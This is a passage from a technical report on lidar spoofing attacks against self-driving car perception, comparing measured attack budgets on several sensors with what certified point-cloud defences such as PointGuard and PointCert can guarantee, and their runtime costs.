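Some recent attacks target localization programs rather than object detectors. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) made three of these programs misjudge a vehicle's position by more than 4.2 m, which is wider than a typical lane. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) injected false walls that move towards and away from the lidar. In indoor tests with a real VLP-16 lidar, this disrupted three localization programs in nearly every trial.

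### What depends on the sensor

The VLP-16 is an old design with 16 beams and a predictable scan, and most spoofing studies have used it. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random, or give the pulses a pattern that they check on return, known as fingerprinting. Manufacturers added these features to stop lidars from interfering with one another. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues injected as many points as they could into seven models:

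| Lidar | Generation | Points injected | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS1-32 | new | 28 | 0.7° |
| XT32 | new, with fingerprinting | 113 | 70° |
| L515 | new | 321 | 82° |
| Helios | new | 3,203 | 34° |
| VLP-16 | first | 6,523 | 83° |
| VLP-32c | first | 9,711 | 73° |
| Horizon | new | 19,182 | 103° |

The attackers could choose the shape of the false object only on the VLP-16. The VLP-32c fires two lasers at once, so false points always came in pairs at the same distance. On the five newer models, the attackers could not predict the pulses and had to fire at random. The 19,182 false points on the Horizon are therefore poorly suited to imitating a car, although they would ruin much of the scene.

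Removal attacks still work on newer sensors, because an attacker can scramble an object's points without controlling where they end up. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues report a removal attack that needs no synchronisation with the sensor and can clear more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough for five cars. Against fingerprinting, the attack's success rate was only 2.1%. Two years later, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues bypassed fingerprinting, removing at least 96% of the points within a window 20° wide and 16° high on all three models they tested.

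Even on the VLP-16, an attacker can't place false points exactly. A false point misses its intended distance by about 10 cm, and the whole pattern jumps by about 35 cm from one sweep to the next. These errors may not help the detector much, because Hallyburton and colleagues found that points scattered at random around a chosen spot fooled detectors about as well as points arranged in the outline of a car.

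### Measured budgets and simulated ones

Many figures for the damage from spoofing come from simulation. Hallyburton and colleagues explain that by 2021 real lasers had achieved only mild success in creating false detections, so researchers added false points to recorded point clouds while the equipment improved. Their own study simulated more than 75 million attack scenarios, too many to stage with a laser. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues removed points with real equipment but studied the resulting collisions in a driving simulator, under ideal conditions for the attacker.

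Early simulation studies assumed that an attacker could place 200 points exactly as planned, but according to Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, nobody had demonstrated or measured that control. They then measured an attack that could inject more than 6,000 points across 80° of the view. They cite an estimate that a convincing car directly ahead needs about 2,000 points across 15°, so an attacker can inject the complete car without exploiting a detector's tendency to accept sparse ones. The 6,000 points also exceed the roughly 1,500 at which Sun, Cao and colleagues expected their front-view defence, sequential view fusion, to fail.

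Nagata and colleagues' study shows how simulation and hardware tests can support each other. They simulated false walls spanning 80° of the view, a width taken from earlier hardware measurements. With the spoofer at 100 places along each of three routes, the attack succeeded 87.2% of the time on average. The indoor test confirmed that the attack works with a real laser, but not that it would succeed as often on streets.

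### The certified sizes beside the budgets

Liu and colleagues report their main results for PointGuard with 30 altered points on a single object, and Zhang and colleagues report theirs for PointCert with 50. With the same settings, PointGuard could cover at most 86 modified points and PointCert at most 100, even if the vote were unanimous. COMMIT, the certificate for lidar boxes, does not cover added or removed points.

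The 2020 spoofing budget was already larger than these certified sizes, and the 2023 budget is at least 60 times as large. But the certificates are for classifiers that receive a single isolated object, so comparing the numbers directly can mislead in either direction. A road scene has far more points than one object, so 200 false points are a much smaller share of the input. But it also contains many objects, each with only a small share of the points.

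The size of a guarantee also depends on whether the certificate counts an attack as adding, deleting or modifying points. The VLP-16 normally reports only the strongest echo in each direction, so a false echo usually replaces a real one from the road or a building behind it. Although spoofing papers use the word "injected" for such a point, it counts as modified under PointGuard and PointCert, and their guarantees are smallest for modified points. The attacker adds a point only in directions with no real echo, such as open sky. Removal can also count as modification, because the attack on newer lidars moves many points to random distances instead of deleting them.

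### The same formulas for a whole scene

Where no source is named, the figures from here on are this report's own calculations, based on the published formulas.

Suppose an attacker adds 200 points to a KITTI-sized scene of 120,000 points, 300 of which come from a car. PointGuard and PointCert only assign labels, so the question in this example is whether there is a car at that location. Suppose 80% of the votes are yes and 20% are no.

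For added points, PointGuard's guarantee holds if

C(120,200, k) / C(120,000, k) − 1 < 0.8 − 0.2

where k is the number of points in each subset. The largest k that satisfies this is 281. A subset of 281 points contains on average 281 × 300 / 120,000 = 0.7 points from the car.

In PointCert, each added point can flip one vote from "yes" to "no", so "yes" needs a lead of 400 votes to survive 200 added points. If all the votes agree, 400 groups are enough, with an average of 0.75 car points in each. If the votes split 80 to 20 in favor of "yes", PointCert needs 667 groups.

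The table repeats the calculation for false points that replace real ones and for the 2,000 points of a complete false car, always with an 80 to 20 split. It assumes that none of the replaced points belong to the car.

| Attack on the scene | Largest PointGuard subset | Car points in it | PointCert groups needed | Car points in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points added | 281 | 0.70 | 667 | 0.45 |
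| 200 points replaced | 213 | 0.53 | 1,334 | 0.22 |
| 2,000 points added | 28 | 0.07 | 6,667 | 0.04 |
| 2,000 points replaced | 21 | 0.05 | 13,334 | 0.02 |

The 80 to 20 split is too generous. About 49% of 281-point subsets contain no point from the car, so the network has no basis for recognising the car in them and no reason to vote yes.

An impossibly good network would recognize the car whenever a subset contained even one of its points, and never otherwise. Smaller subsets would more often contain none of the car's points, while larger ones would be more likely to include a false point. At the best subset size, PointGuard could guarantee the 300-point car against about 88 added points, and PointCert against about 56. For a guarantee against 200 added points, the car would have to return about 680 points with PointGuard and 1,070 with PointCert.

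A real network needs more than one point from a car. If it needed 16, the car would have to return about 6,800 points to supply that many to a subset of 281, and only a very close car returns that many.

For the larger budgets, even the size of the scene no longer helps. At the rate Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues measured, a full turn of the VLP-16 has about 28,800 firing directions, so 6,523 false points take up 23% of them. If all of those replace real points, more than half of all three-point subsets contain at least one false point. PointGuard could then guarantee nothing with subsets of three or more points, even if the vote were unanimous.

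PointGuard's guarantee would not cover even the smallest budget, the 28 added points measured on the OS1-32. Against that budget, PointGuard could use subsets of nearly 2,000 points, which would leave about five on the 300-point car. But the OS1-32 has only about 32,000 firing directions, so the same car would return roughly 80 points, and the subsets would have to be smaller. With 80 points on the car, even the impossibly good network could withstand only about 23 added points.

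### Why certifying one region does not help

As with boxes, dividing the scene into regions fails if the attacker puts all the false points in one region. Suppose that region contains the 300-point car and 100 points from the surrounding road. After the attacker adds 200 points, PointGuard's condition allows subsets of only one point. Before the attack, that point belongs to the car three times out of four, so the network still gets less than one car point on average.

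A region of empty road is even harder to protect. Suppose the space where a false car would appear contains 20 points from the road surface, and an attacker adds 200 false ones. A voting guarantee needs most samples to contain no false points, but even a sample of one point would be false 91% of the time. In a region with n real points, PointGuard cannot certify against n or more added points at any subset size, and PointCert can certify against at most n/2.

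PointCert ignores groups without points, but it could instead count each one as a vote for "no car". With 401 groups, 200 false points could change at most 200 votes, so a false car would always be outvoted. However, a real car that returned only 200 points would be missed for the same reason.

Changing the voting rule again cannot fix this. Suppose the attacker replaces 200 echoes from an empty road with the echoes a real car would have returned. The spoofed point cloud is then identical to the one the real car would produce, so any detector that judges each sweep on its own must give the same answer for both. If such a detector is guaranteed not to report a false car on empty road when up to 200 points are altered, it therefore cannot detect a real car there that returns 200 points or fewer.

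Real spoofers place points with errors of about 10 cm, so they cannot copy a car exactly. A detector might learn to notice these errors, but they cannot strengthen a certificate based only on the number of points, which must hold even if the attacker can put each point anywhere.

### Using the attacker's limited angle

Counting points also ignores the angle. PointGuard's proof allows the 200 false points to be spread all around the vehicle, but a single spoofer affects one wedge of the lidar's view. For camera images, researchers have built certificates on a similar limit, that a printed patch covers only one part of the picture. A lidar version for an attacker confined to 20° could work like this:

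1. Blank out a wedge 25° wide and run the detector on the remaining points.
2. Move the wedge by 5° and run the detector again, until the wedge has gone all the way round. This takes 72 runs.
3. Report every object that at least one run finds.

One of the 72 wedges completely covers the attacker's 20°, wherever it lies. In that run, the detector receives the same points as it would without an attack. If the detector finds a car in all 72 runs on the clean cloud, no attack within any 20° can make that car disappear, however many points it changes.

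The number of false points no longer matters, which is a large improvement. But the object has to stick out of the wedge far enough for the detector to recognise it. The table shows how much of some common objects would remain in view if the lidar faced them squarely.

| Object | Distance | Angle it fills | Left outside a 25° wedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, 0.5 m wide | 5 m | 6° | nothing |
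| Rear of a car, 1.6 m wide | 5 m | 18° | nothing |
| Side of a car, 3.9 m long | 5 m | 43° | 18° |
| Side of a car, 3.9 m long | 10 m | 22° | nothing |
| Side of a lorry, 12 m long | 10 m | 62° | 37° |

The certificate could therefore cover a lorry crossing the road or a car close alongside, but not a pedestrian or the car in front, which are the obstacles an attacker would most want to hide. For these, it guarantees only that an attack elsewhere in the scene cannot make them vanish. This is still useful because in some detectors, disturbed points in one place can affect the detection of objects far away.

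False cars remain a problem. Most of the 72 runs include the attacker's wedge, so at least one will probably report the false car. Requiring a detection to appear in all 72 runs would remove it, because the false car is absent from the run that blanks out the attack. But the same rule would delete every real object narrow enough to fit inside the wedge. The scheme can therefore protect against removal or injection, but not both, and in either case it guarantees detection of an attacked object only if the object is wide.

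The spoofing angle is also a less dependable limit than it looks. It grew from under 8° in 2020 to more than 80° in 2023, and a wedge of 85° would hide even the lorry in the table. Covering a second spoofer would take a second wedge. A certificate based on 20° would depend on what one team's equipment achieved in 2025. The scheme would work best on sensors that already resist spoofing. If every attack on the OS1-32 stayed within the 0.7° that injection reached, a much narrower wedge would be enough, and most of a car's rear, which spans 4.6° at 20 m, would remain visible.

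Such a certificate would also cover some attacks that use no laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how flat mirrors can redirect a lidar's beams to create phantom obstacles or conceal real ones. The light comes from the sensor itself, so random timing and fingerprinting probably would not stop these attacks. But a mirror changes only the beams that hit it, and a 1 m wide mirror fills only about 6° of the view at 10 m.

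Looking for the affected wedge directly is easier than proving a guarantee about it. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a check called azimuth-based detection (azimuth is the horizontal angle). On recorded and synthetic examples of their removal attack, it caught every attack and passed 99.98% of the unattacked data. At that rate, a car checking ten sweeps a second would still get a false alarm about every eight minutes. An attack that scatters points instead of deleting them might also look different enough to escape the check.

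### Thousands of runs for every sweep

A VLP-16 completes about ten sweeps a second, and Yoshida and colleagues say a self-driving car's perception software usually runs at 10 to 20 frames a second. PointGuard runs its classifier 10,000 times for each input, so a detector using the same number of runs per input would have to run 100,000 times a second to keep up with ten sweeps a second.

PointPillars processes 62 point clouds a second, so voting on a single sweep would take 161 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h would travel 2.7 km. Keeping up with the sensor would take about 1,600 graphics cards. Small subsets would speed up the first steps of the network, but its image stage processes the whole ground plan regardless of the number of points.

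| Method | Detector runs per sweep | Time at PointPillars' speed |
|---|---|---|
| PointGuard | 10,000 | 161 s |
| PointCert with 667 groups | 667 | 11 s |
| Blanking out wedges | 72 | 1.2 s |
| Time available at ten sweeps a second | | 0.1 s |

PointCert took only about half a second per object in Zhang and colleagues' tests, because a classifier for small groups of points is much faster than a detector.

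The car has to do this extra computation while driving, because PointGuard and PointCert defend the detector by taking a vote on every lidar sweep. Developers can't avoid it by computing the certificates in advance. Adversarial training, by contrast, doesn't slow a detector down on the road.

Fewer votes would sometimes be enough. If 100 subsets all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, then by PointGuard's formula the true share of that answer is at least 90.6%, with the same 0.01% risk of error. Using only 100 subsets would cut the time to 1.6 seconds. But unanimous votes require subsets in which the car is easy to recognise, which the scene calculation rules out. The vote is also nearly tied under the strongest attack that a certificate allows, and 100 samples are too few to show which answer has the majority.

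Defences without a guarantee can run fast enough to keep up with the lidar. A system by You, Hau and Demetriou uses the previous 20 frames to predict where objects should be, and flags a detected car that has no history. It runs 41 times a second and caught more than 98% of false cars in their tests, but those cars appeared in only one frame. A car driving at 60 km/h takes more than five seconds to get from 110 m to 20 m away from a roadside spoofer, which is long enough for a false car to acquire a history.
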